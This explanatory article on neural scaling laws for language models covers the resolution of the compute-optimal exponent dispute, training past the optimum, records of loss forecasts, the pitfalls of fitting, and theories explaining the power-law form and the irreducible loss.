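Here N is the number of parameters excluding the embeddings. When N is 1 billion, the embedding table adds about 5 percent. When N is 10 million, the table makes up half of all parameters, and when N is 1 million, it makes up more than four fifths.

If the loss really depends on the total parameter count, as in the 2022 formula, then the size term shrinks roughly as N^(−α/3) in very small models, because the total there grows roughly as N^(1/3). Replacing α with α/3 in the formula for the best split raises the exponent from 0.51 to 0.76. Adding parameters appears to reduce the loss less than it really does, so the calculated optimum has more of them.

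The 2020 models ranged from sizes at which embeddings matter to sizes at which they barely do. Pearce and Song used the 2022 formula to simulate training curves for 20 models over the same range, counted parameters the 2020 way, and fitted a power law. They got an exponent of 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

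The difference between estimates of how fast loss falls with compute has a similar explanation. In the refitted formula, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Kaplan and colleagues had found that total loss fell as C^−0.057, before they corrected for batch size. When Pearce and Song fitted their simulated curves in the 2020 manner, without a loss floor and excluding embeddings, they got an exponent of −0.069, closer to the 2020 figure.

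Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the 2020 experiment and corrected it one step at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, in more than 900 runs. Each row below keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

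| Setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understated the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest.

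Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments, it lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run. Many small models should ideally have finished training before then, so completing warmup meant training them on too much text. All models also used the same batch size, which was so large that the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

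All these problems are worst in small models and fade as models grow. Each made the best model for a small compute budget look too small, while barely affecting the results for large budgets. This made the line relating model size to compute too steep, so the error grew the further anyone extended it.

In the copy of the 2020 setup, a straight line accounts for at least 99.8 percent of the variation in the best model size. The line fits the repaired version no better, so the quality of the fit would not have revealed the problem. The two versions differ in the best ratio of tokens to parameters. On one of the two datasets, that ratio fell from 1,536 at the smallest compute budget to 8 at the largest in the copy, but stayed between 14 and 16 in the repaired version. When Porian and colleagues extended the repaired line to Chinchilla's compute budget, about 23,000 times their largest, it predicted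 a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

Both teams agree that the true exponent is about 0.5 and that much of the 2020 error came from leaving part of the network out of the parameter count. They also agree that matching the learning-rate decline to each run lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split of compute between model size and data. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the gap between the 2020 exponent and 0.5 to the counting, while Porian and colleagues attribute less than half of it to that cause.

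The two teams disagree partly because they were explaining different numbers. The 2020 paper gives two exponents, 0.88 from the raw runs and 0.73 after correcting for batch size. Pearce and Song tried to explain the 0.73, which already corrects for one of the problems that Porian and colleagues had to fix. When Porian's team kept their tuned settings but restored the old count and the long warmup, they got 0.72. Their account is more complete because they found the warmup problem and worked at roughly the scale of the original study. They did tune their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favored that ratio, but their own checks suggest the effect is small.

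The exponent is not always 0.5. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found 0.578 on one of the datasets that Porian and colleagues used, and attributed this to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on the same text more than once.

### Training past the optimum

Developers have since gone well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of models with downloadable weights, lists Meta's Llama 3 70B at 214 in April 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B at 554 that September. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, was trained on 14 trillion tokens, or about 440 per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio roughly tripled every year from 2022 to mid-2025. Small models have even higher ratios. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video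 company Bilibili that was trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,500 per parameter.

All of this is consistent with the 2022 law, which covers only training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. The law doesn't include the cost of running the model afterward, which rises with the number of parameters.

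Training EXAONE 4.0 took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the refitted formula, a model with 102 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. EXAONE therefore used about 2.4 times as much training compute as necessary, but it is less than a third of the size of that larger model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model saves 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. These savings offset the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, which a popular model can produce. The calculation assumes that the formula holds for EXAONE's training text and at such a high ratio of training tokens to parameters, and the 2022 experiments don't establish either.

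For many of the largest recent models, the ratio of tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which is 484 per active parameter but only 15.5 per parameter in total. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the leading open models of this type are commonly trained on several hundred tokens per active parameter. It gives the cost of running them as one reason. The other is that adding experts seems to shift the optimum toward fewer active parameters and more text, so some of what looks like overtraining by the 2022 rule may be close to optimal for these models.

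## How well have scaling laws predicted the loss of larger models?

The 2020 and 2022 laws gave different ways to split compute between parameters and tokens. Developers also use scaling laws for a simpler job, predicting the loss that a large run will reach. To judge such a prediction, we need to know its error and its extrapolation range, which is the predicted run's compute divided by that of the largest run used to fit the curve. We also need to know whether the researchers recorded the prediction before the run. Someone who fits a curve after the run has finished can, perhaps without noticing, choose the formula or leave out awkward runs until the curve passes through the right point.

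### The forecasts so far

GPT-3 was the first large-scale test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) compared OpenAI's new models with the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had found a few months earlier. The trend continued over two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure." The researchers made this comparison after training, and it was an easy test to pass. The law predicts that loss falls by only 21 percent over that range, so a 2 percent deviation in loss would look small on a graph but would be about a tenth of the predicted improvement.

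OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which also contains a forecast of coding scores, describes a much longer extrapolation. The team trained small models with the same method as GPT-4 and fitted

L(C) = a·C^b + c

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss, a term they took from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest of them used at most 2 × 10²¹. The quantity they predicted was GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training set. They made the prediction shortly after the run started and used no partial results from it.

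OpenAI says the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows GPT-4 on the fitted line, but gives no error figure. It also published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the forecast came first. The GPT-4 forecast is still the longest extrapolation covered here, by a factor of more than 30.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, publicly registers its forecasts before training runs begin. Its *About Delphi* describes a family of models trained on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. A scaling law fitted to the smaller models, using 300 times less compute, predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2 percent.

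Marin then tried a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a forecast of 2.252 and that the finished model had a lower loss. Although a lower loss is better, this result counts as a miss for the forecast, just as a higher loss would.

The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to models that learn from jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The researchers fitted a law to runs at ten compute budgets, the largest being 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and used it to predict the loss of five models trained afterward with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26 percent and the worst was 0.66 percent. For each combination of budget and model size, they had tried several learning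 rates and random starting points and kept only the best run.

The largest model with a known forecast error is Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 80 billion of them for each token and trained on 50 trillion tokens. Researchers at Meta made the forecast in *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026), using a method for predicting the loss throughout training as well as at the end. The method uses a pattern that earlier researchers had noticed. The loss curves of small and large models have almost the same shape if every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter and the learning rate follows the same schedule. The curves nearly coincide once they are rescaled to the same training length and final loss. The researchers could therefore take the curve's shape from small models and its end point from an ordinary scaling law, and combine them to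 predict the loss at every moment of training.

For the end point, Bu and colleagues used the law that Microsoft had fitted:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428·(C/10²²)^(−0.177)

They took the shape of their curve from Microsoft's five smaller models and from the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints (saved copies of the model), all from the first 23 percent of training. The curve was off by 0.34 percent on average over the remaining checkpoints and by less than 0.3 percent at the end. This is weaker evidence than Marin's forecast because they made the curve after Microsoft had published the results and used a little of the run itself.

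| Predicted run | Compute (FLOP) | Extrapolation range | Time of the prediction | Error in final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | about 100 | after the run | "slight (if any)" |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | at least 10,000 | shortly after the start | no figure |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | 10²³ | 300 | before the run | within 0.2 percent |
| Particle-physics models | up to 3.4 × 10²⁰ | up to 113 | before the larger runs | 0.26 percent on average |
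| MAI-Base-2 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | about 130 | after the run | within 0.3 percent |

Loss changes so slowly that the 0.3 percent error should be compared with the improvement the forecast was meant to capture. Microsoft's law gives a loss of 0.95 for the largest of the five smaller models and 0.80 for MAI-Base-2, so a forecast of no improvement would have been wrong by 18 percent. The actual forecast was good both as a share of the improvement and in terms of compute. Its error was 0.0024 nats, which is less than 2 percent of the fall between the two models and about the difference that 13 percent more compute would make.

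This record may make scaling laws look more accurate than they are, because people are more likely to publish a forecast that came true, and a company whose large run missed its target has little reason to say so. The Marin forecasts are few, but they deserve extra weight because the team had to commit to them in advance.

### How a good fit can give a bad forecast

The curve that OpenAI used for GPT-4 has a floor, and the curve that Kaplan and colleagues used doesn't. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true loss is

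L(C) = 1.7 + 1.8·(C/10¹⁸)^(−0.15)

and a researcher who doesn't know this trains four models, at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. There is no noise in the measurements. The researcher draws the best straight line through the four points on logarithmic axes, which gives a pure power law with an exponent of 0.058.

| Compute (FLOP) | True loss | Pure power law | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (fitted) | 3.50 | 3.45 | −1.4 percent |
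| 10¹⁹ (fitted) | 2.97 | 3.02 | +1.4 percent |
| 10²⁰ (fitted) | 2.60 | 2.64 | +1.4 percent |
| 10²¹ (fitted) | 2.34 | 2.31 | −1.4 percent |
| 10²² | 2.15 | 2.02 | −6 percent |
| 10²³ | 2.02 | 1.76 | −13 percent |
| 10²⁴ | 1.93 | 1.54 | −20 percent |

Within the fitted range, the line accounts for 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the loss and is never wrong by more than 1.4 percent. One step beyond the data, the error is more than four times as large. Just before 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the predicted loss falls below 1.7, which no model could reach.

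The only warning is that the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a curve. This pattern is easy to miss or attribute to chance because there are only four runs and the gaps, at 0.03 to 0.05 nats, are not far above the random variation of 0.02 nats in the 2020 runs.

GPT-4's published chart shows the same thing with real models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports two fits to the chart's points, which span about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A pure power law has an exponent of 0.067 and explains 96 percent of the variation. Adding a floor of 0.92 bits per word raises the exponent to 0.120 and the variation explained to 99.99 percent. The exponent nearly doubles because it now describes only the reducible loss, the part above the floor. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase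 in compute removes two thirds of the reducible loss.

Including a floor would make the forecast exact in the invented example, because four exact measurements are enough to recover all three constants. Real measurements contain errors, though, and the fit can magnify them. Suppose the largest run's loss is measured 1 percent too high, at 2.36 instead of 2.34, and the researcher fits the correct formula by least squares. The estimated floor rises from 1.70 to 1.83, and the predicted loss at 10²⁴ FLOP rises from 1.93 to 2.00, an error of nearly 4 percent. This is much better than the pure power law's 20 percent error, but the estimate of the floor is nearly useless.

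Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found this with real models. They fitted the same kind of law to several different samples of 128 runs each, using models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but spread apart farther from it, because the samples gave very different estimates of the floor. A curve extrapolated far enough ends up at its floor, so comparing two designs that way amounts to comparing two bad estimates of the floor.

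Lourie and colleagues ran into the problem when they compared two places to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer in a steady range. Putting them before each block (pre-norm) gave the lower loss at all the sizes of interest. When they let each design have its own floor, the extrapolated curves crossed and the other design (post-norm) eventually had the lower loss, but pre-norm kept the lower loss when they assumed a shared floor. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right, and favored pre-norm partly because it did better where they had measurements and partly because it was easier to tune.

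### What else can spoil a fit

The 2022 formula from Hoffmann and colleagues predicts loss from both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. It has five constants to estimate, and the additional input gives it more ways to go wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and concluded that it is "not a great predictive model". Its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and tested runs grew. The formula was mainly meant to find the best split of a given compute budget between parameters and tokens, which it can do reasonably well even if it gets the level of the loss wrong.

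Once a developer has chosen a recipe, loss depends only on compute, and the three constants that OpenAI and Microsoft used are enough. Li and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that every extra variable or constant adds noise and makes the fit harder, so researchers who only want the best ratio of tokens to parameters should often fit that ratio directly.

Small changes to a formula can matter even when the extrapolation is short. Bu and colleagues used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the training curve of a model with 7 billion, about a threefold increase in compute. Their formula leaves out the irregular start of training and fits the baseline from which it measures the loss. Its predictions were off by 0.16 percent on average, compared with 1.06 percent without those two changes.

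Poorly chosen training settings can hide a scaling law, because the law describes the best loss that each size of model can reach, and a badly tuned model doesn't reach it. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 16 they still couldn't estimate it reliably. With 64 they could see the law but it extrapolated badly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

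Small models need this much searching because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, about 8 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. A researcher who makes the same modest effort at every size will therefore measure the small models as worse than they are, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for large models too optimistic. Searching with small models takes relatively little compute. If tokens grow in step with parameters, one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

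In the same experiments, lowering the learning rate toward the end of each run, instead of keeping it constant, cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98 percent. The way parameters were counted, which had been central to the dispute over the best split, made little difference to the predicted loss.

Li and colleagues tested how much the fitting choices matter. They used the 2022 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They changed one choice at a time and looked at the split between parameters and tokens that the resulting law recommended:

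- **Learning rate.** The best value was 0.001 for their largest models and 0.004 for their smallest. Using one value for every size, instead of finding the best for each, changed the law dramatically.
- **Range of models.** Leaving out everything above about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the law recommended fewer than 18 for large budgets, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it recommended more than 22.
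- **Checkpoints.** Adding measurements from partway through training sometimes made the fit more stable, but not dependably.
- **Starting values.** A fitting program can get stuck at a poor answer close to its first guess. On the 2022 runs, starting from the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published gave nearly the same constants back, even though a search from 4,500 different starting points found a closer fit.

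The result on starting values is the most worrying, because using published constants as a first guess seems sensible but can make a wrong law look confirmed. However, these tests concern the recommended split, which is harder to estimate than the loss. Two laws can disagree about how big a model should be and still predict almost the same loss for the same model.

Of the 51 papers in the survey, 28 describe how the curve was fitted, 19 provide their analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or models. Most of the papers that report the number of data points used fewer than 50. Only 13 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters, and most did not meaningfully test their scaling law. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely cover.

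### Formulas that allow bends

All the formulas so far assume that one steady trend continues, apart from a gradual approach to a floor. Some curves change slope along the way. In 2022 Ethan Caballero and three colleagues proposed a more flexible formula, the broken neural scaling law, which joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^c₁/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

Here y is the loss or error, x is the resource that grows, and a is the floor. When x is small, the last bracket is close to 1 and the reducible part falls as x^(−c₀). When x is large, the bracket shrinks as x^(−c₁), so the reducible part falls more steeply, as x^(−(c₀+c₁)). The curve bends where x^c₁ equals d, and f sets how gradual the bend is. For a curve that becomes flatter, f is negative and the inner exponent uses its absolute value. A simple sum of power laws can also bend, but only toward a flatter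 slope.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended this to several inputs at once, such as parameters, tokens, training steps and learning rate. They also added terms for cases where increasing an input can make the model worse, such as setting the learning rate too high or rereading a small training set too many times. They fitted the formula to part of each dataset and measured the error on the rest, which lay beyond the fitted range. The table gives the typical error for language models. The simple formula is the one from 2022, except in the last row, which uses a version that allows for repeated text.

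| Runs | Simple formula | Bends only | Unified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' runs | 1.7 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Transformers, constant learning rate | 7.2 percent | 4.0 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Recurrent networks, constant learning rate | 3.1 percent | 3.1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Models trained on repeated text | 6.2 percent | 2.0 percent | 0.8 percent |

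The unified formula extrapolated best in 8 of 9 language tests and 14 of 23 image tests, including tests of task scores. The improvement is largest for runs that depart from the usual training recipe. The simple formula was already within 2 percent on the 2022 runs, which had well-matched learning-rate schedules.

One objection is that a formula with enough constants can fit anything, including noise. A formula with one input and one bend has six constants, and each further bend adds three. The unified formula can have many more, yet most scaling studies have fewer than 50 runs to estimate them from.

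Caballero and colleagues have a partial answer. They compared their formula with three simpler versions that can trace all the same curves if given enough bends. Although equally flexible in that sense, the simpler versions usually extrapolated worse, so building in the right structure helped, such as a floor that stays fixed whatever the other inputs do. The researchers also chose the number of bends by testing each option on larger runs left out of the fitting data, which penalizes bends that only fit noise. They report that the formula extrapolated accurately from few points in an experiment that varied the number from 9 to 900.

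That last experiment used a toy problem in which a small network has to work out whether the number of 1s among 4 particular bits, hidden in a string of 40, is even or odd. Researchers can repeat such a run hundreds of times and average away the noise, which nobody can afford to do with a large language model. All the comparisons in the table also use runs that had already finished. Nobody has yet published a forecast of a frontier model using the flexible formulas, as was done with simpler curves for GPT-4 and Delphi, and the simple three-constant curve with a floor did well on both GPT-4 and MAI-Base-2.

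The same toy problem shows a limit that more data can't remove. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, and then its error falls. The unified formula predicted the fall correctly when the fitted points came close enough to it. Caballero and colleagues also fitted noiseless points generated from the formula itself. Even then, they could extrapolate past a bend only if some of the fitted points lay near it. If a bend lies far beyond the largest run in the fit, the smaller runs look the same as they would without it.

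## Why does loss follow a power law, and what would make it level off?

Fitting a power law to existing results can't rule out a bend at much larger scales, so a theory of what causes the power law would give a better reason to expect the trend to continue. Several theories now exist, and they variously attribute it to the geometry of the data, the range of skills needed to predict text, the statistics of language, or the design of the network.

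### Approximating a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat learning as the task of copying a smooth surface with flat pieces. Imagine a hilly landscape whose height depends on two coordinates. You could divide the map into square cells and lay a flat, tilted tile over each. More parameters allow more and smaller tiles. With d coordinates instead of two, the argument goes like this:

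- If N tiles fill the space, each has sides of length s = N^(−1/d).
- Across one tile, a smooth surface curves away from the flat tile by an amount proportional to s².
- The loss above its floor is proportional to the square of that gap, and so to s⁴.
- Replacing s with N^(−1/d) makes the reducible loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

The exponent for parameters is therefore 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data manifold. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network maps its data onto this surface, which has one dimension for each independent way the data can vary. A small photograph contains thousands of pixel values, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, so d is much smaller than the number of raw inputs.

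This would explain why a power law can hold over such a long range. Halving the side of every tile takes 2^d times as many parameters. If d is 53, even a millionfold increase in parameters shortens the sides by only 23 percent, so the change is gradual. It would also explain why better network designs have often left the exponent unchanged, as the Baidu team found in 2017, since d depends mostly on the data.

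To test the theory, the researchers trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 relevant inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighboring points in the students' last layer. For a teacher with three inputs, d was 2.98 and 4 divided by the exponent was 3.3. For a teacher with six inputs, the values were 5.3 and 4.9. They then trained students on the sum of the two teachers' outputs, a problem with nine inputs. The theory predicts that only the larger part should set the exponent, because a network can learn the two parts separately, and the results matched this prediction.

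The theory fits language less well. The exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 laws implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model. This doesn't contradict the theory, which gives 4/d only as the lowest likely exponent. Their method of measuring d also becomes unreliable above about 20. However, the theory concerns the reducible loss, and the exponent of 0.076 came from a fit without a floor. The refitted Chinchilla formula includes a floor, and its exponent of about 0.35 implies a d of only 11 or 12, which is much further from the measured value.

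Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. More training examples bring the nearest one closer to any new case, at a distance that shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent for data also depends on 1/d. When one resource is fixed and the other is already far larger than needed, they expect the gap between the loss and its limit to shrink instead in proportion to 1/D, or to 1 divided by the network's width, whatever the data. Experiments on several image datasets gave exponents close to 1, as predicted. The link between d and the exponent held for teacher and student networks but was less clear for real images. Merging 100 image categories into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. This suggests the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the categories the network has to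 predict.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given one or lacks it. In their account, a well-trained model learns the most common quanta first because those reduce the loss most, and a larger model also learns rarer ones.

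The power law comes from how often text calls for each skill. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word appears about 1/k times as often as the most common one. Michaud and colleagues assume a slightly steeper version for skills:

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where p_k is the share of predictions that need skill k. A model that has learned the first n skills still fails on predictions that need the others, so its reducible loss is proportional to the sum of all the remaining p_k. That sum is approximately proportional to n^(−α), which is a power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α).

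The researchers measured an α of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly released language models. At that value, the thousand most common skills cover 46 percent of predictions, the first million cover 70 percent, and the first billion cover 83 percent. Most of the remaining loss is always in a very long tail of rare skills.

They built an artificial task to test whether this can happen in a real network. The task mixes 500 versions of the odd-or-even puzzle that Caballero and colleagues also used, and some versions appear much more often than others. The network learned each version suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, and the average loss fell smoothly along a power law.

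The evidence from language is much weaker. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. Some groups were recognizable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The loss on most tokens also fell gradually as models grew. The theory can explain this if most tokens draw on many skills, but the researchers acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

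The theory also makes a prediction about data that seems to be wrong. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the data exponent should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the parameter exponent of 0.348 would imply a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. The 2020 laws also have a larger exponent for data than for parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually gives too small an exponent for training steps as well.

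*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives Zipf's law for skills from percolation, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. Depending on how densely the data points are linked, the model behaves either like a long list of separate skills or like one smooth surface. The separate-skills and smooth-surface theories may therefore be limiting cases of a single theory.

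### Reading the exponent off the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which the paper models as n^(−β). The second is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as the context length n grows, which it models as n^(−γ).

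With P training tokens, the random noise in any measured link is about P^(−1/2). A model can't make use of links weaker than the noise, so it can look back only about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. More training text extends that distance, and the extra context reduces the uncertainty. Combining the two gives

reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The team measured γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and at 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained two kinds of transformer on each collection. The slopes closely matched the prediction, especially for models with longer contexts.

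This is the most impressive match among the theories based on data, because no constant was left to adjust. But it is not fully independent of the models. Nobody can count how often every possible token follows every long passage, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of their own trained models. The datasets are also tiny by current standards, and the theory covers only data, not parameters or compute.

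### A model that mathematicians can solve

Real transformers are too complicated to analyze exactly, so some researchers study simpler systems that also produce power laws. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied a form of linear regression in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*. The data contain many features, whose sizes and weights in the right answer both decline as power laws from one feature to the next. A random projection reduces these features to the number of parameters in the model, which trains on each example once.

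The loss in this system has four parts:

- what a model of that size could never learn
- what it could learn but hasn't yet
- features that the random projection has distorted, which it learns very slowly
- noise from training on random examples one batch at a time

Which parts matter most depends on how steeply the two power laws in the data decline. Paquette and colleagues found four phases, with three further subdivisions, and calculated an exponent for each. In one case, simulated training runs gave an exponent of 0.648 for loss against compute, compared with a predicted 0.643. In a large share of cases, the best model size grows as the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla study found for language models.

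They also found that the measured exponents were still changing at the amount of compute one A100 chip provides in a day, even though the data and training method stayed the same. Near the boundary between two phases, the exponents could take an extremely long time to settle. A fitted law can therefore look like a straight line while its slope is still drifting toward its final value.

### A theory based on network design

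Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, combines three papers from 2025 and 2026 into an account in which the power law comes mainly from how language models work. The reducible loss has three terms:

L = c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/τ^(1/3) + E

Here m is the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token), ℓ is its depth in layers, and τ is training time, adjusted for the learning rate. The width term arises because a model has to represent far more features than it has numbers per token, so the features overlap and interfere. This interference shrinks as 1/m. The depth term arises because most layers make similar small corrections, whose errors average out as 1/ℓ. The training term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the probability a model gives the right token approaches 1, the training signal fades, and the remaining error shrinks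 only as τ^(−1/3).

The number of parameters, N, is about 12m²ℓ. If width and depth grow in proportion, m and ℓ each grow as N^(1/3), so the first two terms shrink as N^(−1/3). Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, D, so the last term shrinks as D^(−1/3). With the best split of compute, C, between parameters and tokens, N and D each grow as the square root of C, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

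That exponent, 0.167, is close to the 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla formula and the 0.177 in Microsoft's law for its MAI models. Liu also fitted the three terms to about 200 of the recovered Chinchilla runs and got exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, with an average error in the loss of 0.4 percent. The depth exponent is weaker support than the others because the theory allowed either 1 or 3, and Liu used the data to choose between them. The theory also explains why Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly matters. The best ratio of width to depth is about 70, but any ratio from 30 to 180 adds less than 5 percent to the reducible loss.

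If design causes the power law, a better design could make it steeper. Liu suggests that layers that built on one another's work, instead of averaging out errors, could remove the depth term. A model that first narrowed the vocabulary to a few likely tokens might remove the training term, though Liu is less confident about that. Liu offers no way to remove the width term.

| Design | Reducible loss | Fall from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
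|---|---|---|---|
| Current transformers | C^(−1/6) | 32 percent | 64 times |
| Depth term removed | C^(−1/5) | 37 percent | 32 times |
| Training term removed | C^(−1/3) | 54 percent | 8 times |
| Both removed | C^(−1/2) | 68 percent | 4 times |

The last row is Liu's most optimistic estimate, a bound on what could happen if a model had ideal solutions to both problems. Nobody has yet built such a model.

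### Does the line have to continue?

None of these theories guarantees that the slope will stay the same. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a data manifold might be shaped like a pancake, with some dimensions so thin that only very large models can use them. For those models, d would be higher and the exponent would fall. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, the slope would change if skills too rare for today's models to learn followed a different pattern from the common ones. Liu is the most confident, arguing that the three terms will keep shrinking at every finite scale.

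None of the theories gives a reason to expect a language model's loss to level off above the irreducible loss while parameters, data and training all keep growing. The slope may change, but the loss should keep falling to some extent.

Theories disagree about what could change the slope. Liu argues that the exponents don't depend on power laws in the data, while Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponents from those power laws. Liu's theory gives an exponent of 1/3 for parameters in any well-shaped transformer. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the loss of 77 public models on the same recent web text. Assuming the same loss floor for all of them, they found exponents from 0.19 for Pythia to 0.31 for Delphi. This range seems to count against a universal exponent, but the families also differ in their training data and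 recipes, so it isn't a clean test. Lavie and colleagues describe the structure of data as the leading explanation. They also caution that exponents can change with how the data were prepared, and that the power law itself may partly reflect the limited set of formulas researchers fit.

### The irreducible loss

Researchers can't measure the irreducible loss directly, because nobody knows the true probability of each possible next token. They usually estimate it by fitting a formula to a set of training runs and taking the formula's constant term, E, which amounts to extrapolating to an infinitely large model with infinite data.

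Such an extrapolation is fragile. For the Chinchilla runs, the original fit gave an E of 1.69 and the refit gave 1.82. That difference of 0.13 greatly changes what more compute could achieve. The table shows how much compute each set of published constants requires, as a multiple of Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming the best split between parameters and tokens.

| Target loss | With E = 1.69 | With E = 1.82 |
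|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 2.4 times | about 40 times |
| 1.85 | 14 times | about 10,000 times |
| 1.80 | 160 times | impossible |

The refit is more reliable, but its standard error of 0.03 equals the gap between 1.82 and 1.85, so even the middle row is only approximate.

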